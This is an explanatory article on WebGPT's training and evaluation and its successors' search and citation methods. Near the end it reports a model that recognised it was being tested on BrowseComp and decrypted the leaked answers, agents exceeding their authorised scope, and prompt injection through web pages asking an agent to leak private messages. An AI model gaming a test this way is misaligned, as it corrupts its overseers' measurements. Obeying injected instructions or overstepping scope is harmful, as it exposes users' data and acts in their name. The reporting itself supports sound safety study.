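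The attempts differ because the model samples its commands and answers at random from its probabilities. Each attempt includes its own browsing, so the largest system can search the web in 64 different ways and compare the resulting answers. Nakano and colleagues suggested this as one reason best-of-n worked better than reinforcement learning, since it is hard to predict whether a search will find anything useful. Reinforcement learning also makes a model's attempts less varied, and therefore less useful to compare, which may explain why combining the two methods helped so little.

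Best-of-n also stays close to the behaviour-cloned model. The KL divergence between its answers and the original model's is:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 64, the divergence is about 3.2 nats, and for the reinforcement-learning model it is about 12. Best-of-n divergence grows very slowly with n, and reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 attempts, according to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*. However, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reinforcement learning needs much more divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement.

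### Predicting how well best-of-n will work

To choose n, the team needed to know how good the selected answers would be for different values of it. Asking people to compare answers for every value would have been slow and expensive, so they used a second reward model, the validation model, to grade the answers that the first one selected. For a question q, they wanted to estimate:

Rₙ(q) = E[ R_val(A*) ]

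A* is the answer, out of n random ones, that the original reward model, R_train, scores highest. R_val is the validation model's score for that answer.

The obvious method is to generate n answers, select one, grade it, and repeat until the average is stable. But each repetition takes n complete browsing sessions and gives only one grade, and the answers are not reused for other values of n. Nakano and colleagues instead generated a larger set of N answers once and averaged over every possible group of n within it. They didn't have to go through the groups one by one. If S₁ to S_N are the answers in order of R_train, from lowest to highest, the average is:

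Σᵢ [ C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n) ] · R_val(Sᵢ), summing from i = n to N

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Answer Sᵢ ranks highest in a group only if the other n − 1 members come from the i − 1 answers ranked below it, and there are C(i − 1, n − 1) ways to choose them. Dividing by the total number of groups, C(N, n), gives the share of groups in which Sᵢ ranks highest.

Take N = 4 and n = 2, and suppose the two models score the four answers like this:

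| Answer | R_train | R_val | Pairs it wins | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | 0.1 | 0.2 | None | 0 |
| S₂ | 0.4 | 0.5 | With S₁ | 1/6 |
| S₃ | 0.9 | 1.1 | With S₁ or S₂ | 2/6 |
| S₄ | 1.6 | 0.8 | With S₁, S₂ or S₃ | 3/6 |

The estimate for best-of-2 is (1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1.1 + 3 × 0.8) / 6 = 0.85. The obvious method would have divided the four answers into two separate pairs, while this one uses all six. The same four answers also give estimates for every other n up to 4:

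| n | Average R_train of the selected answer | Average R_val of the selected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 1.43 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 0.80 |

To get an overall figure for each n, the team averaged these estimates over many questions.

### Why validation needs a second reward model

In the example, the original model's score rises with every increase in n because adding answers to a group can't lower its maximum score. It would rise even if the scores were random. The validation score peaks at n = 3 and then falls because the validation model doesn't give its highest score to S₄, the answer the original model scores highest.

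Any reward model makes errors, and selecting the highest score favours answers that it overrates. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a simple case in which the score is an answer's true quality plus independent random noise. If both are normally distributed with an average of zero, the expected quality of an answer with score s is:

E[quality | score = s] = s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

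If the variance in answer quality is three times the variance of the noise in the scores, an answer that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1.5. Using the same model to select and evaluate answers would still give it a 2. A second model, trained on different comparisons, makes partly different errors, so it is less likely to overrate the same answers.

Random noise of this kind would make the gains smaller than they appear, but it would never lower true quality. In practice, too much optimisation against a reward model can lower it. Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its choices. When they optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, the score from the larger one rose at first and then fell, both with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same with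 real people. After enough optimisation, their reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries that people liked less.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked no better than stopping training earlier, although they warned that this might depend on the training settings. The developer therefore still needs an independent measure of quality to know when to stop.

WebGPT's validation model is an imperfect substitute for human judges. It was trained on judgements from the same pool of labellers as the original, so if they tended to trust a certain kind of unreliable website, both models could learn to favour it. Nakano and colleagues found that the validation model predicted human preferences well for up to 64 attempts, but they expected it to become too optimistic with enough attempts, because selection would eventually favour answers that both models overrate. They also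 did not use it for models trained with reinforcement learning, because its scores predicted human preferences less reliably for those models.

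## How good were WebGPT's answers, and what did the judges measure?

People preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to those of the humans it had learned from, by a small margin. The model gave far fewer false answers than GPT-3, but still made more errors than a person on questions designed to expose misconceptions. The human judgements used in its training and main test measured whether sources supported an answer, which is easier to check than whether the answer was true.

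### How labellers compared two answers

Nakano and colleagues showed each labeller a question and two answers with their references. A comparison took about ten minutes on average, and the full procedure was:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or is unsuitable.
2. Read the first answer, and rate the trustworthiness of the references it relies on.
3. Mark each claim in the answer for its level of support and its relevance to the question.
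4. Rate and mark the second answer in the same way.
5. Compare the answers for unsupported information, irrelevant information, useful information and coherence.
6. Choose the answer that would be more useful overall to the person who asked, or call it a tie.

Labellers did not have to do their own research. They counted a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. "Factual accuracy" in these comparisons therefore means agreement with sources the labeller trusted.

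Trusted sources can be wrong. One demonstrator, explaining why society considers certain words "bad", wrote that some racist comparisons date back "hundreds of centuries", which would mean tens of thousands of years. The phrase comes from the Dictionary.com article the demonstrator quoted, so a labeller who trusted the site and followed the procedure would have accepted the claim.

The instructions for the overall choice gave most weight to whether an answer contained unsupported information, then to whether it dealt with the core question, and then to any other helpful information. Coherence, citation errors and irrelevant information usually mattered less. The reward model was trained only on the overall choice. For most of the project, labellers had to complete every step in only 10% of comparisons, and in the rest only the overall choice was compulsory. Many of the training judgements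 may therefore have been less careful than the full procedure suggests.

The team hired 56 contractors, most with a university degree, and five people supplied about half of the data. Labellers agreed 73% of the time, counting a tie against a preference as half an agreement. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. Ignoring ties and assuming labellers made mistakes independently, 73% agreement would mean that each picked the better answer about 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73), and that about one training label in six was wrong.

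### What influenced their choices

Labellers could add a written reason for their choice. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, compared 50 of these reasons with 50 from experts in fields such as biology and law. The experts had judged answers written by GPT-3 and by people. They mentioned factuality 36 times, compared with 20 for the labellers. Completeness was the deciding factor in 12 of the experts' choices and 6 of the labellers'. The labellers more often decided on conciseness or specific detail. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups.

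The groups judged different questions, and the experts wrote more than three times as much, so they had more room to mention any quality. But it makes sense that labellers would rarely judge completeness, because someone without expertise can compare a claim with an extract but can't easily tell what the answer has left out.

Xu and colleagues also tested QAFactEval, an automatic measure of how well an answer agrees with its source documents. It matched the labellers' choice of the more factual answer in 69% of 149 pairs. It matched only 54% of their overall preferences between two model answers, which is close to chance. QAFactEval is an imperfect measure, but these results suggest that other qualities often outweighed support from sources, even though the instructions put support first.

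The citations themselves may also influence a vote. *Search Arena* (2025) found that users of AI search tools favoured answers with more citations, though they slightly disfavoured answers that cited Wikipedia. But *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people in two other collections of votes preferred fewer but more varied citations, and penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. WebGPT's labellers had detailed instructions about support, so they were probably less swayed by appearances than ordinary users.

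### WebGPT against human writers

Nakano and colleagues compared the largest model's answers to ELI5 questions with two kinds of human answer. In both comparisons, a tie counted as half a win:

| | Against demonstrators | Against top Reddit answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Labellers with the detailed instructions | New contractors with brief instructions |
| References | Shown for both answers | Removed from WebGPT's answers |
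| Way of checking facts | Against the references | With a search engine |
| Preference for WebGPT | 56% | 69% |

A model that copied its demonstrators perfectly would win half of its comparisons with them, so the team took WebGPT's 56% win rate as a sign that human feedback was essential. But a model can also beat the people it copies by being more consistent. According to OpenAI's summary, WebGPT and the demonstrators had similar factual accuracy, so the advantage lay in other qualities.

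The result also favours WebGPT in one respect, because the model made 64 attempts at each answer while a demonstrator spent about 15 minutes writing one. A reward model trained on the same kind of judgement then chose between the model's attempts. WebGPT could match people at writing answers that these labellers liked, but people might have done better if they could also choose from many drafts.

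Nakano and colleagues gave several reasons for trusting the Reddit comparison less. Facts are hard to check without references, even with a search engine, and brief instructions leave it unclear what the judges are looking for. WebGPT's style also differs from that of Reddit users, so judges could often have told the answers apart. Some Reddit answers contained links that the judges weren't allowed to open. Reddit users also want original, simple explanations, which the team didn't want to measure. Many questions get only a few low-effort answers, such as the podcast recommendation that was the top answer to the question about "bad" words.

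These are good reasons not to read much into the higher figure. But the Reddit comparison is the more independent test, even if the competing answers were weaker, because its judges looked claims up for themselves and could not be swayed by citations. The team didn't mention this advantage. The best model of Krishna and colleagues, an earlier system that used far less computation, had won only 23% of comparisons with the top Reddit answers.

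### TruthfulQA

ELI5 questions are mostly sincere requests for an explanation, and WebGPT had trained on thousands of them. To test it on less familiar questions, the team used TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions, trying many candidates on GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently got right.

An answer counts as truthful if it makes no false claim, so "I have no comment" is truthful but not informative. These are the results for the largest models, with the GPT-3 and human figures from Lin and colleagues:

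| Source of answers | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, standard question-answering prompt | 20% | 18% |
| GPT-3, prompt that encourages truthfulness | 58% | 21% |
| WebGPT, best-of-64 | 75% | 54% |
| Human with internet access | 94% | 87% |

Much of GPT-3's 58% score came from declining to answer. With the prompt that encourages truthfulness, it answered "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions, and about two-thirds of its informative answers were false. WebGPT almost always tried to answer, and at most a third of its informative answers were false. The human baseline comes from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with a suggested time of two minutes each.

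WebGPT had large advantages over GPT-3, since it could search the web and made 64 attempts at each question. Nakano and colleagues also used people to score WebGPT but an automatic judge to score GPT-3. This makes little difference, since the automatic judge gave GPT-3 with the more truthful prompt 57% and human raters gave it 58%.

The team also cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens and removed unfinished sentences, because TruthfulQA is designed for short answers. This accidentally left about 3% of the answers empty across the three model sizes, which counted as truthful. The effect is small compared with the gap between WebGPT and GPT-3, and it can't have raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative.

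### TriviaQA

TriviaQA has a fixed list of accepted answers, so the score doesn't depend on what a labeller finds convincing. For this test, Nakano and colleagues used the largest behaviour-cloned model without best-of-n. They fine-tuned a separate GPT-3 model on 256 trivia questions to turn WebGPT's long answers into short ones. For comparison, they fine-tuned another GPT-3 model in the same way but gave it only the questions.

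The team also reported results separately for questions that overlapped with TriviaQA's training set. UnitedQA was the best existing system, and the table shows the version with a full set of results:

| System | All questions | Question also in training set | Neither question nor answer in training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 alone | 58.7% | 75.9% | 39.0% |
| GPT-3 with WebGPT's answer | 69.5% | 86.3% | 52.4% |
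| UnitedQA-E | 68.9% | 89.3% | 44.3% |

Browsing raised GPT-3's overall score by 10.8 points. It helped most, by 13.4 points, on questions with no overlap, where GPT-3's own memory was weakest. WebGPT scored eight points higher than UnitedQA-E on these questions but lower on repeated ones. The team attributes this to WebGPT having trained on far fewer TriviaQA questions, which gave it less opportunity to memorise them.

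A combined version of UnitedQA scored 70.5% overall, slightly more than WebGPT. WebGPT used far more computation and could search the live web, except for the trivia sites the team blocked, while UnitedQA searched only the documents supplied with the test. The comparison with GPT-3 alone is therefore better evidence of what browsing adds.

### Best-of-n against reinforcement learning

When labellers compared the largest models, they preferred best-of-64 to plain behaviour cloning 68% of the time, and the reinforcement-learning model to plain behaviour cloning 58% of the time. Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-64 brought little improvement over best-of-64 alone.

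On the reward model's scale, a preference rate of 68% corresponds to a difference of about 0.75 points, and 58% to about 0.32. By comparison, doubling the number of demonstrations raised a behaviour-cloned model's score by only about 0.13 points, and doubling its parameters by about 0.09. If the trend had continued, the team would have needed more than 50 times as many demonstrations to match the gain from best-of-64.

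Best-of-n allows many searches and avoids the delicate tuning that reinforcement learning requires. Nakano and colleagues also suspected that reinforcement learning over-optimised the reward model. Most of the reward model's training answers came from behaviour-cloned and best-of-n models, so it was trained on fewer answers of the kind that reinforcement learning produces. Combining the methods doesn't solve this problem, because both rely on the same reward model and can exploit the same errors.

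Reinforcement learning's early advantage over behaviour cloning came partly from a weak baseline. The team closed much of the gap by carefully tuning how long behaviour cloning ran and how randomly the model chose its words.

Later research suggests that the amount of comparison data also limits how far optimisation can go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the average improvement in true quality:

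gain ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

K is the KL divergence from the original model, M is the number of comparisons, and σ is the spread in the quality of answers. p, between 0 and 1, reflects how useful comparisons for one question are for other questions. Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), moving further from the original model can't raise the limit, and the developer risks over-optimisation.

WebGPT had about 16,000 training comparisons, so the logarithm lies between 3.5 and 10.4 for any p from 0.001 to 1. Best-of-64 is below this range, at about 3.2 nats, and reinforcement learning is above it, at about 12. This fits the team's suspicion, but it is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that answer quality is normally distributed and nobody has measured p for WebGPT.

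Gao and colleagues also warned against using KL divergence to compare different methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning was less efficient than best-of-n at first but eventually reached a higher peak in quality. WebGPT's results therefore show only that best-of-n was better for this task, with this reward model and this amount of tuning.

### Which false statements became rarer?

Nakano and colleagues distinguished two kinds of falsehood. Imitative falsehoods, such as GPT-3's repetition of a superstition about broken mirrors, are rewarded by the training objective. Non-imitative falsehoods, which include most hallucinations, occur when a model fails at that objective. Lin and colleagues gave an arithmetic example of the non-imitative kind. When asked for 1,241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14,812 instead of 152,643.

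The distinction matters because a larger model should make fewer non-imitative errors but may become better at repeating misconceptions. Lin and colleagues found that the largest model in the open GPT-Neo/J family was 17 percentage points less truthful on TruthfulQA than one about 60 times smaller. When they changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. This suggests that the misconceptions, not the form of the questions, caused the larger models' lower scores on TruthfulQA.

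WebGPT's share of truthful and informative answers rose with model size, unlike GPT-3's. Nakano and colleagues concluded that WebGPT produced fewer imitative falsehoods because Bing filters out some unreliable sites and the instructions to labellers favoured trustworthy sources. The evidence that it produced fewer is fairly good, since TruthfulQA targets such errors and the gap was large.

WebGPT could still repeat a misconception when it found one in a source, as in its answer about making wishes come true. GPT-3 declined to comment on the same question with either prompt, so it was scored as truthful while WebGPT was not. Nakano and colleagues thought such failures occurred because TruthfulQA's questions differ from those on ELI5, and proposed training on questions chosen to provoke such errors.

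Much of this test is easy for newer models. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, scored close to the likely human level on a version with two answer choices. It also reported that larger models no longer tend to do worse, even when trained only to predict text.

There is less evidence that WebGPT reduced non-imitative falsehoods. The team believed it did, but did not test this directly because labellers found it hard to spot subtle hallucinations. They relied on earlier research in which retrieval reduced hallucination, and on WebGPT's factual accuracy, which was about equal to the demonstrators'. But labellers who miss subtle errors may also overrate factual accuracy. The ELI5 tests also didn't include GPT-3, so they can't show an improvement over it. The TriviaQA gain offers some indirect support, since models often hallucinate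 about obscure facts.

The non-imitative errors the team saw in WebGPT were usually mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources. A careful reader could catch many of these by comparing the answer with the extracts, but a claim invented without a source is harder to catch.

### Leading questions

To test how WebGPT handled questions that contain misconceptions, Nakano and colleagues chose ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions, and wrote a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each. (The printed list has 21 topics.) For the moon landing, the questions were whether it could really be fake, when it happened, and why the government faked it.

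The researchers themselves checked the answers of all three WebGPT models. They marked an answer as inaccurate if they couldn't easily verify more than about a quarter of its central or specific claims. At every model size, affirming questions tended to produce inaccurate answers more often than neutral or sceptical ones.

The team called this result suggestive, and it would be unwise to claim more. With 20 questions per framing, one answer changes a model's score by five percentage points. The framings also differ in difficulty. A model can answer the neutral question about the moon landing with a date, but it has to reject the premise to answer the affirming one correctly.

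The researchers also recorded whether each answer endorsed or rejected the belief. All three models rejected it more often than they endorsed it, and larger models did so more strongly. The framing had no clear effect on this. The experiment only partly supports the paper's statement that WebGPT usually accepts the assumptions in a question.

A seemingly neutral question can still produce a biased answer. The team asked the largest behaviour-cloned model 64 times what a wedding looks like. Twenty answers included the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on another named culture. Eight said that there is no standard wedding, but two of these meant only that there is no standard American wedding. One of those two had the highest reward model score of all 64, so best-of-64 would have selected it.

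## How have later search-based models changed WebGPT's method?

WebGPT's successors still search, read and answer with references, but their developers train them differently. The first successors replaced much of the human-written training data with machine-written examples. Since 2025, researchers have commonly rewarded a model for reaching a known answer rather than for writing an answer that people prefer. This teaches the model to search well but does not, by itself, teach it to cite.

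### GopherCite and compulsory quotation

In March 2022, three months after WebGPT, DeepMind introduced GopherCite, a fine-tuned version of its 280-billion-parameter Gopher model. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) described it in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. Team members Jacob Menick and Geoffrey Irving had also worked on RETRO.

GopherCite sends the user's question to Google unchanged instead of choosing its own searches. It then generates up to 64 answers, each from one of the pages Google returns, and a reward model picks the best. Each answer consists of a claim, a page title and a quotation, with special symbols marking where the quotation begins. Once it begins, the model can only choose tokens that continue an exact passage from the page, so it can't misquote. Even without this restriction, about 75% of the model's quotations were perfect after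 just 60 steps of fine-tuning.

WebGPT collects its quotations before it writes an answer, whereas GopherCite writes the answer first:

P(answer, evidence | question, c) = P(answer | question, c) · P(evidence | answer, question, c)

Here c is the retrieved text. The model has this text when it writes the answer and so may well rely on it, but it chooses the quotation to fit a claim it has already made. Menick and colleagues said their method did not try to guarantee that the quotation reflects the model's actual reason for the claim, a property they called citation faithfulness.

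Human raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether it was supported. An answer was plausible if it was a reasonable, on-topic reply, and supported if the quotation alone was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. This was stricter than the rule for WebGPT's labellers, who also accepted common knowledge. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that does. Its quotation supported this, but the answer was not plausible because it didn't explain anything. Another answer, which gave a date for the events of a poem, was plausible but unsupported because the quoted lines contained no date.

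The team avoided the expense of human demonstrations by showing Gopher a few examples and having it write tens of thousands of answers with quotations. Contractors selected about 5,000 good ones for fine-tuning. The team then trained the reward model on 33,242 human comparisons. These are the shares of answers that raters found both supported and plausible:

| Version of GopherCite | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
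|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuned, best-of-64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best-of-64 (best-of-16 for ELI5) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

The dataset's own human-selected answers and evidence scored 83.5% on Natural Questions. As with WebGPT, selecting among many answers helped more than reinforcement learning did. Combining the two seemed to help on ELI5 but not on Natural Questions. But each test had only about 120 questions, with margins of error around seven points, so neither difference is certain.

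Raters preferred GopherCite's answers to the top Reddit answers 42.9% of the time, and WebGPT's 69% of the time. The figures aren't comparable, because Menick and colleagues limited the GopherCite comparison to questions whose top Reddit answer included a link, and such answers are better than average.

GopherCite can also decline to answer, replying "I don't know" if its best answer scores below a threshold on the reward model. Declining about 30% of questions raised the share of good answers among the rest to 90% on Natural Questions and 80% on ELI5. An operator can adjust the threshold, while WebGPT declined only when the model itself produced a refusal.

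On TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers supported and plausible, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. By the second measure, Gopher scored 21.2% without search, and WebGPT had scored 54%. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The requirement to quote encourages such answers, since few pages state that the drink does not make people grow wings. WebGPT could write a sensible sentence that no source contained, which probably helped it on this test. It also had an incentive to prefer trustworthy sites, whereas GopherCite accepted any page that Google returned.

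### WebGLM and the cost of human labels

WebGPT needed people to demonstrate browsing, write answers and compare the model's answers. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *WebGLM*, replaced all three kinds of data in a 10-billion-parameter system from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI:

| Human data in WebGPT | Replacement in WebGLM |
|---|---|
| Recorded browsing | A Google search, and a small retriever that picks five paragraphs from the results |
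| Written answers | 45,000 answers by a GPT-3 model, filtered by how well they match their references |
| Comparisons of answers | Users' votes on question-and-answer forums |

In a test with 200 questions, only 68.6% of the paragraphs that the original retriever ranked highest were relevant. GPT-3 was 90.2% accurate at choosing which of these paragraphs to use when writing answers, so the team trained the retriever to imitate its choices.

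WebGLM was also faster, because it ran one search and downloaded the results in parallel, which typically took about four seconds. Liu and colleagues estimated that the 13-billion-parameter WebGPT needed about 31 seconds to process a 500-token prompt. Human evaluators preferred WebGLM to this smaller WebGPT and rated it about equal to the 175-billion-parameter version.

The savings had drawbacks. WebGLM couldn't search again if the first results were poor. Forum votes measure popularity, and most forum answers have no references, so votes can't teach a model whether a source supports a claim. WebGLM relied instead on filtering its training answers to teach this.

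### Rewarding the right answer

WebGLM and GopherCite both left the choice of query to the user. Later researchers returned to WebGPT's idea of a model that decides what to search for, but they dropped its demonstrations and its reward model. A well-known early example is Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*. They trained models on questions with short known answers, using this reward:

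r(x, y) = EM(a_pred, a_gold)

EM stands for exact match. The reward is 1 if the model's final answer, a_pred, matches the correct one, a_gold, and 0 otherwise. This removes the risk of over-optimising a flawed reward model, but it only works for questions with a short, fixed answer, so it could not score an ELI5 explanation.

The prompt tells the model to reason, to write a query between two markers whenever it lacks some knowledge, and to give a final answer between two other markers. When the model finishes a query, the program searches Wikipedia and adds the top three passages to the text. The model then continues and can search again.

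This creates a problem that WebGPT didn't have. WebGPT's training kept the description of the browser separate from the command the model wrote, but a Search-R1 attempt is one long text containing both the model's words and the retrieved passages. Reinforcement learning makes everything in a successful attempt more probable, so it would also train the model to produce the passages. Jin and colleagues therefore left the retrieved tokens out of the PPO objective:

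J = E[ (1 / Σₜ I(yₜ)) · Σₜ I(yₜ) · min( ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aₜ ) ]

I(yₜ) is 1 if the model wrote token yₜ and 0 if the token came from a search. The other symbols mean the same as in WebGPT's training, and each token has its own ratio ρₜ and advantage Aₜ. The model still reads the retrieved tokens, but training no longer rewards or penalises it for them.

The team tested the method on Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. These are the scores of the 7-billion-parameter version:

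| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search, no extra training | 13.4% | 18.3% | 3.1% | 18.1% |
| One search, no extra training | 34.9% | 29.9% | 5.8% | 30.4% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 29.7% | 24.2% | 8.3% | 27.6% |
| Search-R1, retrieved tokens included in training | 38.8% | 32.5% | 10.8% | 34.3% |
| Search-R1 | 48.0% | 43.3% | 19.6% | 43.1% |

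Search-R1 trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which gives it an advantage over the untrained methods on those two tests. Its score on MuSiQue is therefore better evidence that it learned a general skill. MuSiQue's questions require several facts from different places, and Search-R1 answered more than three times as many of them as the model that searched once. Leaving out the retrieved tokens raised the average score by 8.8 points. The model also searched more often as training went on, without anyone showing it how.

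Smaller models learned less. The best 3-billion-parameter version averaged 33.6%, compared with 27.0% for a single search. On one of the seven tests, it did worse than prompting the same model to search, without any training.

### What this reward teaches about citing

Exact match rewards a lucky guess as much as an answer based on a reliable page. Search-R1 is also prompted to give only the answer, so there are no citations to reward. The training teaches a model to find information, which a good citation requires, but not to show where the information came from.

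Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, tried to correct this. They trained agents (models that use tools over many steps) on questions that hide several people, places or things behind a chain of clues. An agent can find the answer from one clue and ignore the others. The team therefore had a language model split each question into single facts, and gave credit for a fact only if it passed three checks:

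1. The agent's response names every hidden item involved in the fact.
2. The pages the agent cites support the fact.
3. A chain of supported facts connects it to the final answer.

The total reward combines this with whether the answer is right:

R = (1 − α) · R₀ + α · R₀ · R̂ᵣ

R₀ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. R̂ᵣ is the share of facts that pass, divided by the highest share among the agent's attempts at the same question. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0 regardless of its citations. The team set α to 0.3, so a right answer with half of the best attempt's share gets 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

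The team tested the agents on BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. The table shows the scores of a 30-billion-parameter model with two limits on how much text it could process:

| Training | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.2% | 20.5% |
| Reward for right answers | 16.0% | 18.9% |
| Reward for right answers and cited evidence | 17.9% | 24.8% |

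Reinforcement learning used the 64,000-token limit. With the higher limit, the model rewarded only for right answers did worse than it had before reinforcement learning. We would expect this if it had learned to stop at the first likely answer, while the reward for evidence gave the other model a reason to keep checking.

Still, this reward tests citations only loosely. The judge, another language model, compares each fact with the combined text of up to 20 cited pages. An agent is therefore not penalized for attaching a citation to the wrong sentence, as long as it cites the right page somewhere in its response. The judge also checks only the facts in the question, so other claims in the response can go unsupported.

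More recent methods make the reward more specific. *STAMP* (2026) identifies which cited documents support the answer and gives credit to the search or reading step that first found each of them. *ATTRICITE* (2026) rewards the choice of citation. Its agent sees a passage from a scientific paper with a citation missing and earns a reward for finding the paper that the author cited. It can only choose papers that it has retrieved, which rules out invented references. But another paper might support the passage equally well and earn nothing, so the reward measures agreement with the author more directly than support.

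### Search and deep research products

Commercial systems now range from ones that resemble GopherCite to ones that search far more than WebGPT did. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building AI applications, lists three forms of web search with OpenAI's models. In the simplest, the model passes a query to the search tool and answers from the results. In agentic search, a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem before answering) reads the results and decides whether to keep searching, much as WebGPT did. Deep research extends this process into a long investigation. Chen, Faria and colleagues report in *DR Tulu 2* that a single attempt by a deep research agent often takes hundreds of searches, whereas WebGPT could take at most 100 actions of any kind.

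Longer contexts have also changed what these systems keep from one step to the next. WebGPT kept only its quotations, but an agent that can process 128,000 tokens can keep the pages themselves. The agents trained by Zhang and colleagues can search, open a page and find text in it, but they have no equivalent of WebGPT's Quote command and cite whole pages by address. WebGPT's program guaranteed that every reference contained words from the page, but an address alone gives no such guarantee.

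OpenAI now recommends that developers give each source an identifier, which the model writes between special markers after the claim. The application then turns the identifier into a link. The identifier can refer to a document or a passage, and the model can add a range of line numbers. OpenAI recommends citing passages in most systems, because exact lines are harder for models to cite. It also recommends markers similar to those its models saw in training, since unfamiliar formats lead to more errors. xAI's Grok models use numbered citations like WebGPT's, but each number comes with a web address instead of a stored extract.

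Part of WebGPT's notation has survived at OpenAI. WebGPT's browser displayed each link as a number, a title and a domain, separated by dagger symbols (†) inside heavy square brackets. *ChatGPT Agent System Prompt*, an unofficial copy of the instructions for one of OpenAI's products, has the model cite a page in the same brackets, with a dagger between the page's number and the line numbers. The browser tool for the two open-weight models introduced in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) uses this format too. The format resembles WebGPT's links more than its citations, which were plain numbers in brackets, and is more precise than either because it points to particular lines.

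### How well current agents search

In a comparison Zhang and colleagues published in January 2026, OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, had the highest BrowseComp score, at 49.7%. Newer systems are more capable. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, describes the model as state of the art at browsing. Small open models have improved too. Chen and colleagues, from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, trained a 4-billion-parameter agent that got the best results among open deep research agents on nine of ten tests. It performed about as well as general models nearly 100 times its size.

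BrowseComp scores have become harder to interpret because many of the answers are now online. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reported that answers had leaked through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub discussions, where an agent could find them during the test. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, found the encrypted answers and decrypted them. A filter that looks for shared wording, like WebGPT's, would not catch an encrypted copy.

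### The hazards of live web access

Nakano and colleagues thought WebGPT was very unlikely to do harm through the web, because it could only search and follow links. They also thought it was far too weak to gain further powers. But they expected this to change, and argued that web access should require stronger proof of safety as models become more capable, even during training. They suggested, among other measures, tripwire tests to catch early any model that exploits its access.

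Later models no longer have the restriction that made WebGPT fairly safe. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms and update customer records. The unofficial ChatGPT agent instructions cover websites that require a login, such as Gmail.

These abilities made hostile text on web pages a practical problem. In an attack called prompt injection, a page contains instructions meant for the model, such as a request to send the user's private messages to a stranger. The model reads the page and the user's request as parts of the same text, and may follow the wrong one. This could have led WebGPT to give a bad answer or make a strange search query, but an agent that can use someone's email account could expose private information or send messages in the user's name. Improving a model's ability to follow instructions does not necessarily help it recognise which ones to ignore.

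Agents can also exceed their authorised scope without any hostile instructions. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model does this when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. This is close to the kind of evidence the WebGPT team asked for, although a single test can't cover everything an agent might do online.

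The warning about training had less influence. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used a live web search service during reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues trained their agents in simulation, on a stored collection of web pages that the agents were likely to search for. These agents did as well on the live web as agents trained there, and the cost of search fell from $4,548 to $17.52. The team chose simulation because it was fast and cheap, but it also prevents a model from affecting real websites while it learns by trial and error.

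## Can a reader trace a claim to its source in each design?

A reader of WebGPT's answer can compare a claim with the extract it cites, but can't tell whether the model got the claim from that extract. RETRO's text has no citations, but its operator can directly test the influence of the retrieved passages by changing them and measuring how the prediction changes.

### What counts as attribution

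Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. It applies to a statement s that a person can understand without any context except the time. The statement meets the standard on two conditions:

1. The system provides some parts P of a collection of sources along with s.
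2. A typical listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s".

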